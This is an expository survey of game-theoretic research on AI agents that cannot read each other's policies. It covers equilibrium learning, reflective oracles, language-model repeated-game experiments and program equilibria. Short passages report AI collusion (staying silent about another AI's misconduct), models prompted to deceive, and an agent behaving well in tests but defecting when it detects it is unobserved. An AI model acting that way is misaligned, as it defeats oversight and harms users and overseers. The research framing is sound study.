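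The algorithm also relies on a subroutine that is impractical for large classes of policies. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) replaces it with repeated best-response calculations, which are closer to what developers can do by training a network against a finite set of existing policies. A finite Littlestone dimension is not always necessary. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives an example where the dimension is infinite, but an agent who commits to a strategy first can solve the game without learning anything.

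### Correlated equilibria in very large games

Correlated equilibrium loses its computational advantage over Nash equilibrium in some games where strategies are points in a continuous set. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, explain why with an imitation game like the one in Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof. Two players each choose a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1:

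u₁ = −|x − y|²    u₂ = −|y − f(x)|²

The first player chooses x and wants to match y, and the second chooses y and wants to match f(x), where f is a continuous function. A Nash equilibrium again gives a fixed point of f, which is PPAD-hard to find. In a correlated equilibrium, the best response to a recommendation is the average of the points the player wants to match. Each recommended x is therefore an average of recommended values of y, and each recommended y is an average of values of f(x), so every recommended x is an average of values of f at the recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a set with this property a fixed set.

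A fixed set seems easier to find than a fixed point, because it need not contain one. If f rotates a disc by a quarter turn, the corners of a centred square form a fixed set, although the only fixed point is the centre. The proof handles such cycles by slowing f down, so that each step covers only a small fraction of the distance from x to f(x). If that fraction is 1/10,000, a cycle of 100 points spans at most about 1% of the space. The displacement f(x) − x is then almost the same at every point on the cycle. Since the displacements add up to zero around the cycle, each must be close to zero, so every point is nearly a fixed point of the original f. For fixed sets that are not cycles, the proof combines copies of f slowed by different amounts.

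Computing a correlated equilibrium of such a game is therefore PPAD-hard if the error must be below a certain inverse power of d and the list of recommendations can only be polynomially long. Under the same limits, any method that learns about the game by querying payoffs needs nearly exponentially many queries in the worst case, regardless of any assumption about PPAD. Neither result rules out efficient methods for a fixed, rough accuracy.

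The same paper covers games in which each player's strategies form a polytope (a flat-sided shape) and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. For moderately small errors, the proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. As *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states it, the conjecture is that approximately satisfying all but a small fraction of the gates in certain circuits is PPAD-hard. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in September 2026, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat this part of their result as conditional until human experts have verified that proof.

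The table compares correlated equilibrium with a weaker version that allows only deviations that are linear functions of the recommended strategy.

| Type of game | Correlated equilibrium | Equilibrium under linear deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Finite table of payoffs | Efficient to compute | Efficient to compute |
| Markov game with a last round, visible states and a fixed number of agents | Efficient to approximate | Efficient to approximate |
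| Sequential game with hidden information | Unknown, though low swap regret can take exponentially many rounds | Efficient to compute |
| Concave game in d dimensions | PPAD-hard at fine accuracy | Efficient to compute |

The efficient method for Markov games works backwards one state at a time. Anagnostides and colleagues note that it does not extend to games with hidden information, because the later parts of those games cannot be solved separately. Linear deviations avoid this problem, and learning methods for them have improved quickly. In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides and colleagues reduced the number of rounds needed for an average error of ε from the order of d⁸/ε² to d²/ε², a factor of about a million when d = 10. However, their method first has to transform the strategy set, which may take a lot of computation.

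An example from Pollatos and Marchesi shows how much the permitted deviations matter. A student, who is either good or bad, sends one of two signals to a professor. A mediator recommends a signal to each type of student, and the professor accepts whichever signal the mediator recommended for the good type. A bad student who knows only their own recommendation has a 50% chance of acceptance whichever signal they send. If they could also ask what the mediator would tell a good student, they could send that signal and always be accepted, which would raise the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5. Linear deviations allow the student to ask this question, but the trigger deviations covered by earlier fast-learning results do not.

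### Text as an action

A language model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible messages. A network with a billion 16-bit weights also has finitely many settings, although their number has almost five billion digits. Limits on length and precision therefore make a game finite whether the players choose messages or weights, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

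That equilibrium may depend entirely on the limit. If neither player of the larger-number game can name a number above a million, the only equilibrium is for both to name a million and draw every round. Raising one player's limit by 1 lets that player win every round. In a written version of the game, the player allowed the longer output would have the same advantage.

The limits do not make learning practical, either. Multiplicative weights would have to update 10^5000 weights after each round, which is far too many, as it was with whole policies in a Markov game. Learning is even harder for an agent that sees only the payoff of the message it sent, because the standard regret bounds for such agents grow with the square root of the number of actions instead of the logarithm.

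Grids rely on similar actions earning similar payoffs, but the wording of a message does not reliably predict its effect. "I will yield" and "I will not yield" differ by one word but may lead to opposite outcomes at a crossing. Messages with different wording can also have the same effect, which makes learning easier. The Littlestone dimension of this set of messages is at most about 16,600, and it is far lower if most messages lead to one of a few patterns of wins and losses.

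Developers can limit robots to a short menu of messages, such as "yield" and "go", which makes the game small enough to solve. At equilibrium, no robot can gain by switching to another message on the menu, but an agent that can write freely may still find a message that gives it a higher payoff.

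## Can an agent learn to predict a policy it cannot inspect?

A robot that cannot read another robot's network can still watch that robot and predict what it will do next. Fictitious play does this crudely, because it assumes that the other agent always mixes its actions in the same proportions. A more capable agent would consider whole policies, including ones that react to its own behaviour. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents eventually play a repeated game almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out the policies the other agents actually use. Later work has mostly examined whether any agents can have such beliefs.

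### A grain of truth

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, agents play the same finite game forever and see every action. Each agent knows its own payoffs and starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the policies the others might have. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round and always follows the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff. It does not need to know the others' payoffs or assume that they are rational.

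Suppose robot A thinks robot B has one of three policies, each with probability 1/3. B may always yield, may retaliate (yield until A goes, then always go), or may yield at random two-thirds of the time. The table shows A's beliefs if both robots keep yielding.

| Times B has yielded | Always yields | Retaliates | Yields at random | A's forecast that B yields next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 88.9% |
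| 5 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 6.2% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 99.7% |

A's forecast becomes accurate even though A never finds out whether B would retaliate. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each crossing, as before, yielding for ever is worth 60 to A. Going is worth 70 if B always yields and 25 if B retaliates, so A would go only if it thought there was at least a 78% chance that B always yields. It therefore keeps yielding and never tests its belief about how B would respond, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

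Now suppose that B actually alternates between yielding and going. The first time B goes unprovoked, A rules out the first two policies and becomes certain of the third. From then on, A forecasts a two-thirds chance of yielding at each crossing, even though B is perfectly predictable. A's prior gave B's actual policy no weight, so it lacked what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

A can learn to predict B even if A gives B's true policy only a small prior probability w. The probability A assigns to any sequence of B's actions is at least w times the true probability, so the squared errors in A's forecasts add up, on average, to at most ½ ln(1/w). For w = 1/3 this total is 0.55, so A's forecast can be wrong by ten percentage points or more at no more than 55 crossings on average. For w equal to one in a million, the limit is about 690 crossings.

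Once all the agents forecast accurately and respond well to their forecasts, their play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. As with the retaliating robots, this does not have to be an equilibrium of a single round. Which equilibrium the agents approach depends on their priors.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains why the moving-target problem does not rule out this result, even though B is learning too. Once B's prior, its updating and its way of choosing actions are fixed, they determine what B will do after every possible history. A has to learn this complete rule, which never changes.

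### Why the condition is hard to meet

Each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the other agent, so each agent's prior must give weight to a policy that depends on the other's prior. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which this works. Both agents' priors cover the same list of policies. Each policy on the list cooperates until some round, which may never come, and defects for ever after that round or after any earlier defection. Whatever probabilities an agent assigns to these policies, one of them is a best response, so both agents can choose from the list and expect the other to do the same.

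John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that richer lists of possible opponent policies lead to a contradiction in many games. In matching pennies, if the first player, who wins when the coins match, follows a deterministic policy, the second player could follow a policy that always shows the opposite side, whatever the history. If the first player's beliefs allowed it to learn this policy, it would soon predict the second player's coin and match it. But the coins never match by construction, so the first player's policy cannot be a good response to beliefs that allow such learning.

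Randomising could avoid the contradiction, so Nachbar's theorem needs a condition on random policies. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the theorem says that no set of policies has all four of these properties:

- each agent learns to predict the other
- the set includes simple variations on its members, such as swapping the names of two actions
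- for every random policy in the set, some deterministic one uses only actions that the random policy takes with at least a certain minimum probability
- each agent always has a nearly best response in the set.

The theorem covers games in which no action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, and in which the lowest payoff the opponent can hold an agent to is higher than the most the agent can guarantee itself with one fixed action. In matching pennies these two payoffs are 0 and −1. At the crossing both are 2, so the theorem does not apply.

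Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. Suppose the payoffs of matching pennies change slightly at random before play begins, so that the first player wins 1.003 for matching on heads. That player will randomise only if it forecasts that the second player will choose heads with probability exactly 2/4.003, or about 0.4996. Heads is strictly better if the forecast is any higher, and tails if it is any lower. Since the change in payoffs could have been any small number, an exact tie has probability zero.

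Both players therefore almost always choose a definite side. If each could predict the other, the player about to lose the next round would know it and switch, so at least one of them must keep predicting badly. Harsanyi's robots avoided this problem because each received a new private bonus at every crossing, whereas here the payoffs change only once. Foster and Young's later hypothesis-testing rule also avoids it, because its agents play close to a best response rather than an exact one.

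### Predicting only what happens

Thomas Norman argued in 2022 that Nachbar asks for too much. Agents do not have to predict every policy on a rich list. They only have to predict the play that their own optimising choices produce, and respond well to it. This is possible in many games, but Norman found a class, called MM*, where the conflict remains. Kang defines it with two numbers for each agent i:

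φ_i = min over the others' mixed strategies of i's best payoff

Φ_i = max over i's actions a of i's worst payoff when the others best-respond to a

The first is the payoff the others can hold agent i to. The second is the payoff i can secure by committing to one action that the others see and respond to. A game is in MM* if Φ_i is less than φ_i for every agent.

In matching pennies, if the first player commits to heads, the second shows tails and the first gets −1. Committing to tails also gives −1, so Φ = −1. The second player can keep the first player's average payoff to 0 by showing heads half the time, so φ = 0. The same values hold with the roles exchanged, so Φ is less than φ for both players and matching pennies is in the class. At the crossing, a robot that commits to going gets 7 because the other's best response is to yield. The crossing is outside the class because this is more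 than φ, which is 2.

In matching pennies, a player whose opponent can predict every move loses every round, so it would want to abandon any policy that an opponent could exploit by learning it. A robot that always goes, by contrast, benefits from being predicted.

The restriction excludes only some of the games without a pure equilibrium, though Kang describes it as excluding such games in general. Suppose an inspector may check a worker, who may cheat. The worker gets 0 for complying, 1 for cheating unchecked and −1 for being caught. The inspector gets 3 for leaving an honest worker alone, 2 for checking an honest worker, 1 for catching a cheat and 0 for missing one. The game has no pure equilibrium, because one side would always gain by switching. An inspector that commits to checking gets 2, since the worker then complies. This is more than 1, the lowest payoff to which the worker can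 hold the inspector, so the game is not in MM*.

### Reflective oracles

A more radical approach is to keep the rich list of policies but change what agents can compute. If A predicts B by simulating it, and B predicts A the same way, neither simulation finishes. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed giving all agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle.

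The difficulty is a program that queries the oracle on whether its own output is more likely to be heads than tails, then prints the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle is allowed to answer at random when the two are equally likely, so it returns yes half the time. The program then prints heads half the time, and neither answer is false. The oracle's answers form a fixed point, as Nash equilibria do.

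An agent chooses its action by asking the oracle whether heads is worth more than tails, given the agent's beliefs. If the values differ, the answer determines the choice. If they are equal, the oracle answers at random, so the agent's choice is random too. Two Bayesian agents can therefore play mixed strategies in matching pennies, although neither has a reason of its own to prefer a mixture.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the oracle to build a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. An agent can use the oracle to compute its best response to its beliefs about this class, so those beliefs cover other agents that reason the same way. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), who include two of the same researchers, found that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's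 original problem, and did so themselves. They showed that the class of policies computable with the oracle contains every ordinary computable policy and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. In any known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian agents with such priors eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

They also explain why neither objection applies. The class contains a random policy with no deterministic counterpart, so it lacks the third property on Nachbar's list. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the agents' forecasts to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

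If the agents do not know the game either, Bayesian optimality is not enough, because an agent may wrongly consider an experiment too dangerous and never try it. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. The agent draws an environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. With this method, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

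Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to their answers. But the program cannot compute how close its approximations are, so the result gives no usable time limit. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, although they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. The agents need not read one another's policies, but they do need a shared way to resolve ties, and separately trained agents would have no obvious way to acquire one.

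### Language models as posterior samplers

Kang applies this theory to language models in repeated games. Kang treats a model that reads the record of earlier rounds as a Bayesian learner, citing work on how models adapt to examples in their prompts. However, experiments show that models do not reliably maximise expected payoffs. Kang therefore assumes that a model samples one possible opponent policy from its current beliefs and best-responds as if the opponent were certain to follow it. This rule, called posterior-sampling best response, resembles Thompson sampling.

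Sampling lowers the agent's expected payoff when the agent is uncertain. After ten mutual yields at the crossing, A draws "always yields" about half the time and goes; otherwise it draws "retaliates" and yields. Under A's beliefs, going has an expected payoff of (70 + 25)/2 = 47.5 and yielding has one of 60, so A's plan averages 53.75 instead of 60. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, this loss never exceeds the probability that two independent draws would differ. Here that limit is 0.5, and the actual loss is 0.09.

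The main convergence result for posterior samplers rests on these assumptions:

- The agents see all actions, and the game is not in MM*.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of policies for its opponents, and the true one has positive weight.
- The agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on policies that are equivalent to the truth for its own future payoffs.
- The agent actually carries out the plan that it selects.

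If β is the weight that an agent still gives to policies that are not equivalent to the truth, its plan loses at most 2β, so each agent comes close to best-responding as β shrinks. Kang then proves that for every ε > 0 there is, with probability one, a round after which play stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. A second version covers agents that see only noisy samples of their own payoffs. These agents also draw a payoff table from their beliefs before choosing a plan.

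Satisfying the third assumption may leave the agents worse off. A posterior sampler at the crossing makes a new draw each time, so it will soon go instead of yielding. If A goes and B is a retaliator, A learns the truth but permanently ends mutual yielding. To verify the assumption, Kang uses menus of eight deterministic policies that leave out unconditional cooperators, so an agent is never uncertain whether its partner would retaliate. The verification also supposes that the opponent follows one of the eight policies. In the experiments, however, the opponent is itself a posterior sampler whose actions may depend on random draws, so each agent again faces the original problem of including the other learner in its beliefs.

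### Kang's experiments

Kang tested the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, in which two players want to match but prefer different options. In the third, two sellers take turns running promotions. In the fourth, a helper supports a recipient who may shirk. In the fifth, a seller chooses a product's quality at the same time as a buyer decides whether to buy it. Two fresh copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, and from then on the game continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

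The copies used one of three decision rules. Under the first, the model answered directly with its reasoning switched off. Under the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. Under the third, posterior sampling, the model only picked the opponent's policy from a list of labels. Ordinary code then simulated the agent's possible policies against the chosen policy and played the best one.

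A lenient measure counted any round whose actions fitted either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that direct answers scored 0% in the product-quality game. This is a weak test of equilibrium because it accepts two of the four possible outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and does not check how either player would react to a deviation.

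In the stricter test, play had to follow one particular cooperative path, which the prompt described. The table gives the percentage of rounds that did, first when the model knew the payoffs and then when it had to learn them from noisy observations.

| Game | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15.0 | 99.5 / 72.7 |
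| Promotions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.6 | 100 / 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 4.5 | 99.5 / 79.1 |
| Product quality | 0 / 10.0 | 0 / 5.0 | 100 / 75.0 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows why predicting one action ahead is not enough. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −5 against a defector, so it is the better reply whatever the agent predicts. Cooperating can be better only because of its effect on later rounds. If one defection ends cooperation permanently and the game continues with probability δ, cooperating earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is at least 0.4. The simulation code accounts for those later rounds, but the second decision rule does not.

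These results are better evidence that the planning step works than that the model can predict policies. In the stricter test, every agent was prompted to strongly expect its opponent to follow the cooperative policy, so the model could name the right label without inferring much from the record. Kang therefore presents the test as evidence that agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs.

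Self-play with one model also removes most of the difficulty that opaque agents face. Both copies had the same weights, list of policies and planning code, and their prompts directed them to the same equilibrium. The experiments did not test the model against a model from another developer, an opponent whose policy was missing from the list, or an opponent that had learned how the agent makes inferences and tried to mislead it. An agent with an incomplete list could stay certain of the wrong policy, as the robot did when it faced an alternating partner.

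### Other repeated games between language models

Kang took the idea of predicting before acting from *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), in which Elif Akata and colleagues tested earlier models in a wide range of two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the prisoner's dilemma it kept defecting after its partner defected once. In battle of the sexes, it failed to take turns with a partner that alternated. GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which suggests that it had not been using everything it could infer. Kang also cites 2026 experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fit their decisions.

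Kang's review of other experiments concludes that cooperation between models can emerge, but depends on the opponent and on seemingly minor changes to the prompt. In Kang's own results for the product-quality game, direct answers scored 0% on the lenient measure when the prompt contained the payoffs, and 94.5% in the later version that left them out.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied the situation more systematically. Copies of one model chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and being attacked while passive. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) each played 20 games per condition.

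| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Every game had a ten-round limit, and the third condition differed only in that the agents were told about it. Telling them was enough to make every game end in an attack. This fits the standard argument that restraint has no future value in the last round, so it has none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The models followed this argument only partway, since it implies an attack in the first round.

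The timing of the attacks limits what the experiment can show about learning. In the two-agent games of unknown length, 52 of 80 ended in an attack, and the average of 0.02 means that all but one of these attacks came in the first round. The agents had no record to learn from yet, so their choices reflected only the prompt and their initial expectations. In nearly half of these conflicts, one copy attacked first while the other did nothing, so being copies of the same model did not ensure that the agents anticipated each other.

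The same timing makes the effect of communication harder to interpret. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, but 33 of the 34 attacks in that condition came in the first round. The fall from 65% to 42.5% must therefore have come almost entirely from choices agents made before reading any message. Knowing they could communicate later may have made them more willing to wait, or the longer prompt may have changed their behaviour in some other way.

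## What would change if agents could read each other's policies?

One way to measure the effect of opacity is to study games without it. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, or probabilities over actions. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

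The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the policies are opaque, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and both earn nothing.

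### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and earn 2. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to change.

The same idea works in any finite game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. At the crossing, each robot's threat point is 2. Two programs that yield to exact copies of themselves and go when they meet any other program are therefore in equilibrium,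 and each robot earns 6. They achieve this in a single crossing, whereas the retaliating robots needed repeated encounters.

The theorem also allows very bad equilibria. Suppose both robots' programs yield to an exact copy with probability 1/4, and always go when they face any other program. The robots then collide at 9 crossings in 16 and earn about 2.06 each, less than half of what they would earn in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Neither robot gains by switching, because a robot with a different program would earn at most 2. Readable policies make better outcomes possible, but they don't determine which outcome the players reach.

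Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two will defect against each other. Separately trained neural networks have the same problem, even if they behave identically.

### Proofs and simulations

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The other program's wording therefore no longer matters. No opponent can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate in return.

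When the program plays against a copy of itself, the rule looks circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this circularity. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.

1. If a proof of P exists, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The program's logical system can verify step 1, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable.
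3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

No real program can search infinitely many proofs, but a later version of the theorem covers programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. These programs still cooperate with their copies if the limit is high enough.

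*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other player's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. Suppose players A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program cooperates immediately one time in ten. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also either cooperates immediately or runs A's program, and so on. This chain has an average of ten steps, and only about 1% of chains have more than 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the result of the program it ran, so both players always cooperate.

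An unconditional defector would get cooperation from this program one time in ten, for an average payoff of 0.3 instead of 2. In general, its average payoff would be 3ε, so defecting is worse than cooperating as long as ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Some of these methods are compatible, so designers do not all have to choose the same one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the proof-based program and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The program that looks for exact copies defects against both.

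Simulation is harder with three players. If ε = 0.1 and each program runs both of the others, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the computation may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this with a shared random sequence that limits how many levels of simulation all the programs run. Their programs can achieve any payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem that give every player more than its threat point. They also show that simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve all of the theorem's outcomes.

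### Partial transparency

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies partial transparency. It uses a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. Players choose from eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, the proof-based program and several that simulate their opponent.

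A program now receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, instead of reading its opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its caution level. The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove on average. At t = 0 they reveal nothing about the opponent, and at t = 1 they identify it.

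For each combination of t and α, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and then simulated which one a population of programs would reach. They used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Program i's share of the population, x_i, changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = x_i · (U_i − Ū)

where U_i is the program's average payoff against random members of the population and Ū is the average payoff of the whole population.

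Suppose half of a fully transparent population uses the proof-based program and half always defects. The proof-based programs earn 2 against each other and 0 against defectors, for an average of 1. The defectors earn 0, so the population average is 0.5, and the proof-based share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If unconditional cooperators replaced the proof-based programs, the cooperators' share would shrink at the same rate, because defectors would exploit them.

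At full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. At lower transparency, the result depended on a sharp threshold. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. An agent tends to confuse programs that act alike when it has behavioural information, and programs with similar code when it has syntactic information.

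| Caution level α | Threshold, behavioural information | Threshold, syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With behavioural information and α = 0.8, for example, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. More transparency therefore increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation populations reached.

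The exact numbers depend on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which defects only against the proof-based program, the share of populations that reached full cooperation at full transparency fell to 97.5%. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about proof length. The results above assume one answer to that problem. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency, and partial transparency no longer had a single threshold.

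### When opacity protects

In the prisoner's dilemma, opacity blocks an agreement that would benefit both players. No such agreement exists in matching pennies, where a deterministic policy that the opponent can read is as easy to beat as a predictable one. A player that randomly shows heads half the time is safe from an opponent who knows only this probability, but not from one who can also predict the random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies opponents who can't predict the draw. Mutual transparency doesn't help either player in matching pennies, because both threat points are zero, so the folk theorem allows no payoffs other than zero. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that when one player can simulate the other in a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit.

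However, a robot that always goes at the crossing benefits if the other robot can read its policy. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar game, and another in which simulation harms both players because their cooperation depends on privacy.

Agreements between agents can also harm people outside them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research on sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. These promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do, so customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, such as when one AI system stays silent instead of reporting another's misconduct as it is supposed to. The designer of such a system may want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

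### What counts as reading a neural network?

An agent that can read another's network weights may still be unable to predict what it will do. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Feeding one network's weights into another is also impractical, as Lin and colleagues argued. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) adds that if two networks each took the other's weights as input, at least one would need an input as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

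Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently in the real game. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows that the pure program equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. To change these outcomes, the information players have about each other's programs must rule out at least some of these replacements. Testing an agent from the outside can fail to do this, because the agent might cooperate in every test and defect on any input that it can distinguish from a test.

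Agents could avoid the problem by writing short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when scrambled names hid the purpose of the code.

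But readable code did not always lead to cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each copy was told either to maximise its payoff, to do so without exploiting others, or to use deception where it helped. They applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting population. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff always took over.

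### Running a copy

An agent that cannot interpret a network may still be able to run it. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can let a company's AI system invest her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told the AI to steal, she loses everything and the company gains $150,000. Without more information, Alice refuses in every equilibrium.

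Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do. Let d be the probability that the company has told it to steal. In thousands of dollars, her average payoffs are

trust without checking: 25(1 − d) − 100d

check first: 25(1 − d) − 7

These are equal when d = 0.07. In the new equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If checking cost only $1,000, Alice would check just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. The equilibrium in which Alice refuses still exists.

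The example assumes that the AI cannot tell whether it is in the sandbox, or cannot act on that knowledge. The copy also needs the same memory and inputs as the original. If the AI chooses at random, one run shows only one of its possible choices.

### Knowing that the other agent is similar

Two agents may know that they were trained similarly even if neither can inspect or run the other. This similarity can lead to cooperation only if the agents' policies respond to it. Copies of the same model often attacked each other in Chupilkin's experiments, so similarity alone is not enough.

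In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees one number that measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest example, an agent cooperates if this number is no higher than its threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, A defects 20% of the time and B 10%. With the payoffs above, A gains 1 whenever it defects but loses 3 whenever B does, so its average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1. With a suitable measure of difference, one number can support all the cooperative outcomes that full transparency allows.

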